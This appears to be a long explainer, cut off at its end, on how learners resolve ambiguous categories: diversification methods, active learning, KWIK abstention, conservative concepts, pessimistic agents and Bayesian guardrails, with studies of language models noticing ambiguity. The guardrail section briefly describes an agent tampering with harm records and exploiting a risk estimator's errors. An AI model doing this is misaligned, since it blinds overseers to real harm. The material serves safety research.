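Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that there may be an easier way for the second network to disagree with the first. If it can distinguish labelled images from unlabelled ones, perhaps because they came from different cameras, it can keep the first network's category for the labelled images and reverse it for the unlabelled ones. This is the same trick as gruit, and D-BAT has no mutual-information term to penalise it.

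### What the unlabelled images must contain

Neither method can separate "red" from "fruit" with a pile of raspberries and spinach leaves, because every item belongs to both categories or to neither. The pile must include items that belong to only one, such as bananas or bricks. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed, for a simple problem with two features, that the proportions also matter and that D-BAT and a variant of DivDis need different mixtures. The table applies their result to a learner whose first category is "red".

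| Unlabelled objects | "Red" and "fruit" agree on | DivDis | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas and bricks, in equal numbers | none | steers away from "fruit", which looks like the reverse of "red" | finds "fruit" |
| Raspberries, bananas, bricks and spinach leaves, in equal numbers | half | finds "fruit" | goes past "fruit" towards the reverse of "red" |
| Raspberries and spinach leaves | all | can't tell them apart | can't tell them apart |

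Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on digits joined to cars and trucks. Each method worked best with its own mixture, and its accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points with others. Adjusting the weight on disagreement or adding hypotheses didn't restore the lost accuracy.

They suggest estimating how often the rival categories agree on the unlabelled images and choosing the method accordingly. But an engineer must already have identified the rivals to make that estimate. Someone who hasn't thought of "fruit" won't know whether the pile contains enough bananas. For the fabled tank classifier, the extra photographs would have to include tanks under cloud or empty woods in sunshine, and photographs taken on the same two days would include neither.

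### Too many rivals to list

Stuart Armstrong works on a more ambitious version of the idea, which he calls concept extrapolation and discussed in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The paper *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) defines it as taking features that an agent has learned in training and extending them safely to new environments. When the feature is a goal or a human value, the paper calls this value extrapolation.

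According to a third-party summary, *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, Aligned AI plans to have the AI keep every extrapolation of its reward data that is consistent with training, then pick a safe one. The company's first concrete version of the problem resembles the cows and camels example, with lions photographed in the desert and huskies in other surroundings.

Aligned AI also demonstrated an algorithm on smiling faces with a red bar underneath and frowning faces with a blue bar. It reported that the algorithm separated expression from colour, although colour is much simpler, and needed only one bit of feedback to choose between them. This is weak evidence that the method would find rival categories that nobody had deliberately put in the data, because the company ran the demonstration itself and the problem had two prominent features.

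A learner can't carry out the first step literally, because even the world of 100 objects allows far too many consistent labellings to keep. Any practical method can keep only a small sample of them, and choosing categories that differ as much as possible doesn't make that sample a good one.

Benoit and colleagues proved this with a construction that is easy to reproduce on a small scale. Suppose the new objects are a raspberry, a banana, a brick and a spinach leaf, and the teacher means fruit. The correct labels are yes, yes, no, no. There are seven other labellings with an even number of yeses, counting zero as even, and "red" is one of them. These seven are diverse, since any two disagree on at least half the objects, but none matches the correct labels on more than two objects. In general, with n new objects, a learner can have 2n − 1 such hypotheses, and even the best of them will do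 no better than guessing.

Two hypotheses are often enough in practice because, as Benoit and colleagues found, the second hypothesis, like the first, tends to suit the network's biases. The method works if the intended category is the one those biases favour second, so the choice of network is very important. On two image collections, replacing the best network with the second best reduced accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. With the second-best network for D-BAT on Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group was 57.1% with either two or five hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues always scored the best hypothesis found, so none of these losses came from selecting the wrong hypothesis at the end.

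Which network did best also depended on the unlabelled images. In an experiment with D-BAT, changing only those images lowered a simple network's accuracy from 89% to 55% and raised a ResNet's from 57% to 77%.

A network's second choice may be a category that a person wouldn't consider. After "red", a network that detects outlines easily might find "roundish things" before it finds "fruit". "Red" and "roundish things" both exclude the banana, so a learner that compared only those two would have no reason to ask about it.

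### Listing the possibilities first

Some systems have few enough rivals to list. Neurosymbolic systems combine a neural network, which turns an input into symbols, with fixed logical rules about those symbols. The network can choose the wrong symbols and still satisfy the rules, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) describes a method that starts with an explicit set of these shortcuts and requests whichever label would eliminate the most of them. According to the paper, this should take few labels when the shortcuts disagree in varied ways, but there is no guarantee for the worst case. Someone must also define the symbols in advance, which DivDis and D-BAT try to avoid.

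A language model might supply the list of rival categories for more ordinary problems. In a comment on Yudkowsky's Arbital article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could probably predict what a person would say about two proposed ways to classify a new image. He concluded that the problem was more about motivating a system to check than about its ability to find the alternatives.

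Sampling several answers from a recent model does not reliably reveal the alternatives. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave coding models incomplete descriptions of programming tasks and collected up to 25 programs for each. On average, these programs were less consistent with one another than programs written from complete descriptions, and drawing more samples made the intended interpretation more likely to appear. But on a large fraction of the incomplete tasks, all of a model's programs followed one interpretation, so comparing them would not show that the description was incomplete. Similarly, comparing the networks in an ordinary ensemble does not reveal an alternative when they have all learned the same feature.

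*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) produces the alternatives explicitly, as several clarifications of a question. A model answers ten times under each clarification, and the method measures how much the meaning of the answers changes from one clarification to another. In tests on two sets of text questions, one with 1,141 ambiguous and 830 clear questions, this measure detected underspecified questions better than the other measures compared. It did so for every model, even when the researchers used only one at a time.

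Unlike D-BAT's second network, clarifications can reflect what people usually mean, because language models learn from human writing. But the measure can detect only differences between the clarifications on the list. For the banana, the list would need to include both "if the category is fruit" and "if the category is red things". If every clarification were about the exact shade of red, the answer would always be no, and the question would seem clear.

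## Should the learner ask, abstain or act cautiously?

A learner that has both "fruit" and "red" among its candidates can tell that it doesn't know how to classify a banana. It could ask the teacher, decline to answer when a banana turns up, or act only in ways that would be acceptable under every candidate. Each option has a drawback, and researchers can sometimes calculate exactly how large it is.

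### Choosing a question

A yes-or-no answer isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half the candidates, so a learner may need two questions to separate four of them. Here, asking about the banana and the brick is enough to separate all four.

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which cases a person labels. One standard method, uncertainty sampling, uses a single model and selects the case with the least certain prediction, usually the one whose probability of belonging to the category is closest to 50%. Another, query by committee, was introduced by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky in 1992. It uses several models that fit the labels so far and selects the case on which their predictions differ most.

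Suppose a learner has settled on "red" and uses uncertainty sampling. Its only doubt is where red ends, so it asks about an apple halfway in colour between the strawberry and the yellow carrot. If the teacher means "fruit", she says the apple belongs, and the learner moves its boundary towards yellow. It then asks about a yellower apple, which also belongs. If each question halves the remaining range of colours, ten questions will fix the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance from red to yellow. Although the teacher answers every question correctly, the learner will conclude that the category is "anything redder than the carrot", which wrongly includes the brick and excludes the banana.

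Yudkowsky's Arbital article makes this objection to standard query methods with the example of a tank classifier that asks about brightness. The orange apples, which are fruit but not red, could have revealed the mistake. But the learner considered only categories defined by colour, so it treated every answer as information about colour.

The objection applies to uncertainty sampling because it uses only one model. Query by committee avoids it if the committee includes both "red" and "fruit", since these disagree about the banana. But if the members are all versions of "red", as in an ensemble whose networks share a bias, the learner will again ask about orange apples.

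The teacher can help the learner find a missing category. Taylor and colleagues mention a method, published in 2016, in which the learner proposes a category and asks for a counterexample. If it proposes "red things", a teacher who means fruit can reply with a banana. The learner no longer has to come up with the banana, and in some cases it learns exponentially faster. However, the teacher has to understand the proposal, which is difficult if the category exists only as the parameters of a neural network. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that more complex systems may need more transparent hypotheses.

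### When is a question worth its cost?

Under strong sampling, "red fruit" had a probability of 0.88 after three red fruits, so a learner that chooses it without asking has a 0.118 chance of being wrong (0.88 is rounded). Suppose each question carries a loss of 2, in whatever units measure the teacher's time. Asking about both the banana and the brick removes the risk, for a total loss of 4. If choosing the wrong category carries a loss of 100, the expected loss from not asking is 0.118 × 100 = 11.8, so the learner should ask. If it carries a loss of 20, the expected loss is about 2.4, so the learner should not ask.

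The learner could also ask only about the banana. It would then be wrong if the category was "red object" or "fruit or red", which together have a probability of about 0.04. The table gives the expected total loss for each plan.

| Cost of choosing the wrong category | No questions | Banana only | Banana and brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 40 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 100 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 4 |

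These results depend on how the teacher chose the examples. Under weak sampling, the learner keeps its priors, so its best guess has only a 0.45 chance of being right. Even when the loss from an error is only 20, the expected loss from guessing is 11, and both questions are worth asking. A learner that wrongly assumes strong sampling will save 4 on questions but take a much larger risk than it realises.

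A learner can also ask too many questions. Soares imagines a system that learns what people value from labelled outcomes. It spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. It doesn't ask whether the human-shaped things need brains until "long after the programmers lost interest". The early questions address real gaps in the examples, but those gaps hardly matter to people.

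The same calculation shows why the system needs good priors. Suppose the penalty is 2 for asking a question and 100 for a mistake about either matter. If there is one chance in a thousand that people care about elevation, asking about it avoids an average penalty of 0.1, which is less than the penalty for asking. If there is one chance in two that brains matter, asking avoids an average penalty of 50. A system that gives both possibilities the same probability has no reason to ask about brains first. Soares suggests that a system with a good enough model of people might already have the information it needs to rank the questions. The difficulty would be designing it to use that information correctly.

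Whether to ask also depends on how many decisions a system has to make. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at each step. The agent tries to maximise its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is the product of its chances at each step. An agent with a 99% chance at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps. The goal is an agent that eventually does almost as well as the mentor, while the proportion of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. If the number of questions were the square root of the number of steps, for example, the agent would ask 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million.

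### Answering only when all the candidates agree

A learner often can't choose which objects it sees. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) proposed KWIK learning, a framework for this situation. The learner starts with a set of candidate categories that includes the intended one. Objects then arrive one at a time, possibly in the least helpful order. For each object, the learner can give an answer or say "I don't know", and it sees the correct label only if it says "I don't know". A single wrong answer counts as failure. The number of abstentions is also limited, because otherwise the learner could avoid failure by never answering.

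In the general version, answers can be numbers, such as probabilities. An answer counts as correct if it is within a chosen margin ε of the true value, and the learner's probability of losing must be at most a chosen δ.

The simplest method for yes-or-no categories is to keep the version space and answer only when all the remaining candidates agree. The table shows what happens if the teacher means fruit and five objects arrive in the order shown.

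| Object | Candidates that include it | Candidates that exclude it | Learner's answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry | 4 | 0 | yes | all four |
| Banana | 2 | 2 | don't know (teacher says yes) | fruit, fruit-or-red |
| Spinach leaf | 0 | 2 | no | fruit, fruit-or-red |
| Brick | 1 | 1 | don't know (teacher says no) | fruit |
| Lemon | 1 | 0 | yes | fruit |

The learner abstains only when at least two candidates disagree, so the correct label always rules out at least one of them. With four candidates, it can therefore abstain at most three times before only one is left. The limit for N candidates is N − 1.

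In the fruit lesson, the learner never needs more than two abstentions, because every deciding case splits the four candidates evenly. It can need three when the categories are nested, as with Dalmatians, dogs, mammals and animals. If the teacher means Dalmatians and the learner sees a sparrow, a cat and a poodle in that order, each "no" from the teacher eliminates only the largest remaining category.

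Li and colleagues use the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses among three routes to show why abstaining can be better than guessing. The cost of each stretch of road depends on three features, whose weights the agent doesn't know. After taking the middle route, which costs 13, the agent could guess weights that fit everything it has seen and predict that the top route costs 14. It would then take the middle route forever, although the top route actually costs 12. A KWIK learner works out which costs its observations determine. It finds that they don't determine the cost of the top route, so it tries that route and discovers that it is cheaper.

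### The price of never being wrong

A KWIK learner, which is not allowed to make mistakes, may have to abstain many times when there are many candidate categories. Suppose the category contains exactly one of 100 objects, and the learner doesn't know which. A learner that always answers "no" will make one mistake, when that object appears, and then know the category. A KWIK learner may have to abstain on 99 objects first. Li and colleagues give a similar example with categories that require several yes-or-no features at once. With n features, a guessing learner makes at most n + 1 mistakes, but the number of abstentions a KWIK learner may need grows exponentially with n.

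Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum showed in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* that allowing a learner even one mistake can greatly reduce how often it abstains. Suppose there are 10,000 candidates. If fewer than 100 of them disagree with the majority about an object, the learner answers with the majority. Otherwise it abstains. Each abstention before its first mistake removes at least 100 candidates, so it abstains at most 100 times in this phase. A mistake leaves fewer than 100 candidates, and the learner then returns to the strict method and abstains fewer than 100 more times. The total is below 200, compared with a possible 9,999 if no mistakes are allowed. A more careful version reduces the limit to about 141, the square root of twice the number of candidates.

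Accepting some mistakes is reasonable when they are as minor as putting a banana in the wrong box, but not when they could be irreversible. For this reason, Taylor and colleagues were interested in KWIK learning. They wanted systems that make no significant mistakes after a certain period.

### If the teacher meant "ripe fruit"

The KWIK guarantee assumes realizability, meaning that the intended category is among the learner's candidates. Suppose the teacher means "ripe fruit", which isn't one of the learner's usual four candidates. The strawberry, the apple and the cherry were all ripe. The learner abstains on a ripe banana, and the teacher says that it belongs. The learner then abstains on a brick, and the teacher says that it doesn't belong. Only "fruit" is left, so the learner confidently accepts a hard green apple, which is a mistake because the apple isn't ripe.

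The learner also cannot correct the mistake, because it sees labels only when it abstains, and with one candidate left it never abstains again. The method of Li and colleagues includes a warning for when no candidates are left, but with yes-or-no labels this never happens. The learner abstains only when some candidates predict yes and others predict no, so at least one candidate always survives the teacher's answer.

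The final category can also depend on the order of the objects. If the learner sees an unripe banana before a ripe one, the teacher will say no, ruling out "fruit" and "fruit-or-red". After the brick, only "red fruit" will be left, and the learner will confidently reject every ripe banana. In the game Sayedi and colleagues studied, the learner sees the correct label after every answer, so it would at least discover these mistakes after making them.

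*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxed the assumption by allowing even the best candidate to be somewhat inaccurate. It found that learning could be much slower, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels needed may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the candidates are all weighted sums. If it doubled with each dimension, 20 dimensions would require about a million labels. Tolerating small errors also doesn't help much with the green apple, because "fruit" gives the opposite of the correct answer about an unripe apple, whereas a predicted travel cost can be only slightly wrong.

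For each object, conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels, which may contain both "yes" and "no". It doesn't need a list of candidate categories that includes the intended one. The set includes a label if the object with that label would not look too unusual compared with earlier labelled objects. The sets contain the correct label at about the rate the engineer chooses, such as 95%. To achieve this, the predictor usually has to include both labels for ambiguous objects.

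This guarantee also requires exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the objects carries no information. If the teacher shows only red fruits and carrots, and bananas start arriving later, exchangeability fails. Even when it holds, the 95% is an average over all objects. If bananas make up 5% of them, a predictor could be wrong about every banana and still meet the target. Taylor and colleagues considered such a guarantee insufficient for systems in which even one error could be very harmful.

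### Accepting only the clear cases

A robot that has to bring the teacher something from the category doesn't need to know which category she means. It can bring a raspberry, which belongs to all four possible categories. Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a "conservative concept" as the set of objects that are unambiguously members.

In the fruit lesson, the conservative concept is red fruit. It never includes anything it shouldn't, but it leaves out 15 of the 20 fruits if the teacher means fruit, 20 of the 25 red objects if she means red things, and 35 of the 40 objects if she means anything that is fruit or red. These omissions don't matter if a robot needs only one good example, but they matter a lot if it has to list all the fruit.

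The cautious choice also depends on what the robot is doing. Suppose the category is "things to keep" and the robot is throwing out everything else. If it keeps only the red fruits, it may throw out 35 things that the teacher wanted. It should keep the 40 objects that at least one candidate includes and throw out the other 60.

Taylor and colleagues were mainly concerned about systems that make things. Suppose a system learns from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. A simple concept of "screwdriver" may include extremely tiny ones, which are cheap to produce but useless. A talk published by MIRI gives the example of a toxic sandwich. Ordinary negative examples don't prevent this, because nobody thinks to include tiny screwdrivers or toxic sandwiches. The harder a system searches for the cheapest member of a category, or the one it is most certain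 belongs, the more likely it is to find such a case.

A learner can also be too conservative. A system that accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has seen can't make a new one, because it can't copy any of them exactly. The same happens in the fruit lesson if every possible labelling counts as a candidate. The only objects that every candidate includes are the strawberry, the apple and the cherry, so the robot can never bring anything else. A useful conservative concept therefore needs an inductive bias to exclude candidates like gruit. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what a reasonable one would look like in general, or even whether "conservative concept" was a natural category.

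Caution sometimes protects a learner that has overlooked the category the teacher means. If the teacher means ripe fruit, a robot that brings only red fruits won't bring the hard green apple. But this works only because red fruits are usually ripe. The robot would still bring a fruit that turned red long before it was ready to eat.

### Planning for the worst case

Conservative concepts treat every candidate alike, however improbable it is. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an agent that considers only the more probable ones. Its candidates are models of how the world responds to its actions. The agent ranks them by posterior probability and takes them from the top until they cover more than a chosen share β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan π that maximises

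min V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of the plan under model ν, and the minimum is over the models it has kept.

The robot that throws things out can use the same rule. Under strong sampling, "red fruit" and "fruit" together have a probability of 0.96, so with β at 95% the robot considers only these two. It keeps bananas and throws out bricks, despite a 4% chance that the teacher wanted the bricks. With β at 99%, it also considers "red object" and keeps the bricks.

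An agent that always plans for the worst case will rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter added a mentor. The agent lets the mentor decide when the mentor seems likely enough to do better than the agent's own cautious plan, or when every plan is worthless in the worst case. They proved that, in the limit, the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent may also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions, the agent will learn to favour the one with the higher reward.

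Their main safety result is about events that have never happened, such as a catastrophe that the designers can't describe precisely. If such an event E is simple enough to compute, the agent has a model that matches the real world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, this model fits the observations exactly as well as the true one, so it stays among the models the agent considers if β is high enough. Causing E is then worthless in the worst case, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

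The pessimistic model is built the same way as grue, but this rival is useful because it makes the agent avoid cases on which it has no evidence.

The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of the pessimistic model divided by w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.99999. The designers can reduce this requirement by letting the mentor make the early decisions, which gives the agent time to become more confident in the true model.

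This guarantee is impressive because nobody has to tell the agent what counts as a catastrophe. But for the same reason, it applies equally to good events that have never happened before, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid every new kind of disaster will also leave new kinds of success to the mentor. The proof assumes that the true model of the world is among the agent's models, much as KWIK learning assumes that the true category is among the learner's candidates. The results about reward and asking for help also don't give a time by which they will hold. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of models, and they present it as something for engineers to approximate.

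### A guardrail against harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, applied a similar idea to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's action if the risk of harm is too high. They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, each with a different theory that fits the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. The committee can't underestimate the risk if it uses its highest estimate, but it might if it averages the estimates, because the majority may outvote the member who is right.

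Taking the highest estimate would also let the least plausible theory block an action, so the researchers take plausibility into account. One version of their guardrail multiplies each theory's probability by its estimate of harm, then adopts the estimate from the theory with the largest product. Suppose the risk of an action is 0.1% under a theory with a probability of 99%, and 50% under a theory with a probability of 1%. The products are 0.00099 and 0.005, so the guardrail treats the risk as 50%. The average estimate would be only about 0.6%. If the limit is 1%, this guardrail blocks the action, while one that used the average would allow it.

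Bengio and colleagues proved that this version eventually stops underestimating the risk, provided the observations are independent and come from a source that doesn't change. These conditions rarely hold for an agent whose actions affect what it observes. For the more general case, their guardrail keeps a theory only if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories, then uses the highest risk estimate among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, there is at least a 1 − δ chance that the true theory is always kept. With a prior of 1% and δ at 5%, α must be below 0.0005.

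They tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden rule determines which features increase the reward. The game ends in an explosion if the reward goes above a certain level, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. There are 1,024 possible rules, few enough for the agent to calculate the probability of each.

Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail prevented most explosions when α was small, but it blocked almost every action and the agent earned little. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates, and neither was consistently better. The cautious guardrail has a mathematical guarantee that averaging lacks, but this experiment gives little practical reason to prefer it. The results also depended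 heavily on the limit on acceptable risk. Even a guardrail given the hidden rule allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk would cause an explosion 93% of the time.

The paper also discusses an ambiguity about harm. An agent may learn about harm from records, such as accident reports. One theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when somebody records it. Both fit equally well while the records are accurate. If the agent tampers with the records, the theories make different predictions, but the new data will support the wrong one because they come from the records. Bengio and colleagues propose to keep both theories in the set. If tampering is harmful under the theory of actual harm, a cautious guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, before any misleading data exist.

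Several problems must be solved before the guardrail could protect a real system. Bengio and colleagues note that it can be too cautious, that the probabilities are hard to calculate, and that it must search for a cautious theory each time the agent acts. A neural network that estimated the risk would also make errors, which an agent might learn to exploit. "Harm" is an ordinary-language term, and labelling enough examples to define it would be impractical. The researchers suggest giving probabilities to several formal interpretations instead.

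*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) takes this approach with a system that makes predictions rather than acting. The designers describe the harmful event in words, and the system's posterior can include several interpretations of the description. A guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system gives a prediction with the odds if it gives none, and withholds the prediction if giving it would raise the log-odds by a set amount or more. With a threshold of log 2, for example, the guardrail would withhold any prediction that at least doubled the odds of harm, such as one that raised the probability from 1% to about 2%. An interpretation missing from the posterior could not affect this calculation, just as the missing candidate "ripe fruit" couldn't make the KWIK learner abstain on the green apple.

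## Can a language model infer the intended category from context?

Paul Christiano's comment on Arbital was based on the idea that a learner that knows a lot about people may not need anyone to list the rival categories for it. If a reasoner can predict what a person would say about two rival classifications, he argued, the open question is "about motivation rather than inductive capability". His "knee-jerk response" was to try to build systems that respect people's preferences about how those systems compute, including when to ask.

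The argument works well for the tank classifier. A system that has read about armies can predict that people will still call a tank a tank when the sky is cloudy. The banana case is harder, because the learner can't work out which category this teacher has in mind from knowledge of people in general. But it can predict that people would find both answers reasonable, which is reason enough to ask.

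"Motivation" can mean the behaviour that training has made likely, whether or not the system wants anything. To confirm Christiano's claim, researchers would need to find models that guess in ordinary use even though they can recognise when examples are ambiguous and describe the rival categories on request. They would also need to show that these models ask good questions once training rewards them for it. If the models can't identify the rival categories even on request, the problem is at least partly a lack of ability.

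### Hawks in canyons and directors in museums

In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) built a test called AmbiBench from sentences with two features each. One prompt labels "The hawk is in the canyon" X and "The director is in the museum" Y, then asks for the label of "The hiker is in the meadow". X could stand for animals or for outdoor places, and the hiker is a person outdoors, so the label chosen shows which category was inferred. The other prompts pair religious leaders with pronoun gender, and proper names with negation.

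When a prompt began with an instruction that named the category, people made no mistakes on five of the six features. Two OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. A model of 175 billion parameters without that training did poorly, and so did smaller models with it.

Other prompts blanked out the category's name. People and many of the models then scored about 50%, the expected score when nothing in the prompt favours either feature. But people scored 100% when the hidden category was negation, apparently because a "not" stands out to them.

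In another experiment, people and models labelled up to 20 examples one at a time and were given the correct label after each guess. The two features varied independently, so each example after the first had an even chance of showing which one determined the label. The probability that both features still fit after n examples is therefore 1/2^(n−1), which is below 1% after eight. Tamkin and colleagues compared the results with those of a Bayesian oracle, which guesses until the examples rule out one feature and makes no mistakes afterwards. The model text-davinci-002 did significantly better than the 96 human participants but much worse than the oracle. The researchers warn against calling this superhuman, since the participants may have been tired or distracted. The oracle also has an unfair advantage, because it is given the two features that could matter at the start.

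Tamkin and colleagues suspected that the feedback data happened to include ambiguous instructions followed by examples. To test this, they fine-tuned the plain davinci model on 272 prompts from four of the tasks, then tested it on the other two. The fine-tuned model caught up with text-davinci-002 and seemed to do better over the first eight examples. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied did not help. So few prompts could hardly have taught the model what an animal or a canyon is, so it probably learned to make better use of what it already knew. This gives some support to Christiano's view.

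Asking a good question also requires naming the category. After the 20 examples, the researchers asked the two best models to name the hidden category. The models sometimes could, especially for religious leaders and proper names, but they struggled with the rest. A learner with this difficulty might classify the banana correctly but be unable to ask "Do you mean fruit?"

The same kind of ambiguity can arise in ordinary work. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 two sample commands for creating storage on Amazon's cloud service, both for people with Japanese names and both putting the storage in Japan. For a person whose name wasn't Japanese, the model sometimes put the storage in Japan and sometimes in another region. It used another region far more often for white American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one example with a name of the same origin almost eliminated the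 problem.

### When eight deciding cases are not enough

Prompt writers can add examples that show which category they mean, but a model may not give them much weight. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one prompt, positive film reviews had the label 1 and negative restaurant reviews had the label 0. The researchers then tested the models on texts where the two features disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews.

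The plain davinci model and text-davinci-002 both strongly preferred sentiment to the other features, such as a review's length or final punctuation mark. On tasks with pairs of texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, davinci tended to rely on shallow features like shared words, while text-davinci-002 relied on meaning. Neither model had a clear preference when classifying toxic comments.

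Si and colleagues tried several ways to make the models use the less obvious feature. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, added an instruction, added a short explanation to each example, or replaced half of the examples with deciding cases. The table shows how often each model's answers then followed the intended feature, averaged over all the tasks. A score of 50% means no preference.

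| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanations | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Eight deciding cases | 65.5% | 51.6% |

A learner that discards every category a label contradicts would need only one deciding case, but text-davinci-002 still followed the intended feature only about half the time after eight. Meaningful labels often worked better, but mainly for features connected with a text's meaning. They raised text-davinci-002's score from 28.7% to 95.5% when the intended feature was whether a text came from a government document or from fiction, but lowered it slightly when the feature was whether two sentences shared their words. Si and colleagues suggest that a model may partly be recognising a familiar task in the examples instead of learning the rule from their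 labels, which would favour familiar categories over unusual ones, whatever the teacher meant.

### Do newer models notice the ambiguity?

Those models are now very old. Most recent research is about ambiguous questions and requests, where the wording leaves out information, so it is only indirect evidence about sets of labelled examples.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) is the closest test of Christiano's claim. Su and Cardie used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which annotators had marked as ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When they asked ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When they asked the models the questions directly, over 95% of the responses typically contained an answer. The Claude models asked for clarification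 most often, but on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

This looks like the pattern Christiano predicted, but it may overstate how well the models could detect ambiguity. Most of them were worse at recognising clear questions than ambiguous ones, and a model that called every question ambiguous would label all 575 ambiguous questions correctly without being able to tell the two kinds apart. The ordinary prompts also asked for a direct answer, so a model that gave one was following instructions. The newest of the ten models, GPT-4.1, was more than a year old when the paper appeared.

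Su and Cardie blame training, which rewards responses that people rate as helpful. They didn't test this explanation, but common benchmarks would have a similar effect. *When and What to Ask* (2026) points out that benchmarks typically judge only the final answer and ignore whether a clarifying question could have improved it. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, used a language model to classify questions from several popular benchmarks, and it labelled between 16% and just over half of them as underspecified. A model that guesses what the benchmark's writers had in mind will score better on these questions than one that asks.

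Other models have trouble recognising ambiguity at all. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, collected 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases, 2,414 of them with two readings, like the English "saw the child with a telescope". They asked twelve models, with up to 32 billion parameters, whether each one was ambiguous. Only two models did better than the 57.7% they would have scored by always answering "no". Reasoning step by step improved the results in most cases. The models' English translations also varied more when the Chinese was ambiguous, so the translations reflected some ambiguity that the yes-or-no answers did not show. Training the models to follow instructions reduced this variation and made them overconfident.

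Whether a model should notice an ambiguity may depend on what it knows. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The question itself is ambiguous, which they call world ambiguity. But a model that knows only one cast has only one answer to give, so in their sense the question is not ambiguous for that model.

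Tang and colleagues find out which answers a model has by asking it several times to list all the plausible ones. The model then writes a clearer question for each answer, such as one that specifies the 1967 film, and answers that question several times. An answer counts only if the model reliably gives it again. If no answer counts, the model should abstain. If one does, it should give that answer, and if several do, it should ask for clarification. In most of the tests, this procedure led to better choices among the three actions than asking the model to choose directly. Explaining the rule to the models without making them follow the steps brought little consistent improvement.

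Larger models knew more of the valid answers, but even the strongest of those tested, which included GPT-5.5, knew substantially fewer than the annotators had listed. The researchers acknowledge that the definition leaves out readings that a model can recognise but can't answer. For example, a model may know that there are two Jungle Book films without knowing who was in the older one. It could still usefully ask which film the person meant, but under the rule it should answer "Scarlett Johansson".

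### Listing the readings

A model can also list the possible interpretations and answer each one, so the person doesn't have to clarify. Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to do this in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. If someone asks a film database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model writes out both interpretations and gives a database query for each.

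They trained it by reinforcement learning with two rewards. For an ambiguous question, the reward is the share of valid answers the model finds, so finding one of two earns a half. For a clear question, a correct answer earns one divided by the number of answers the model gives, so listing it with two unnecessary ones earns a third. The training data contain the valid answers but don't have to include the interpretations.

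The table shows how often each model found every valid answer to an ambiguous question. The first two models had only instructions to look for ambiguity. The trained model had 4 billion parameters and learned the conversation and film-style database tasks separately. The last column shows how the version trained on the database task did on a collection that wasn't in its training data.

| Model | Questions about a passage | Database requests | Unfamiliar database requests |
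|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, instructions only | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| 235 billion parameters, instructions only | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% |
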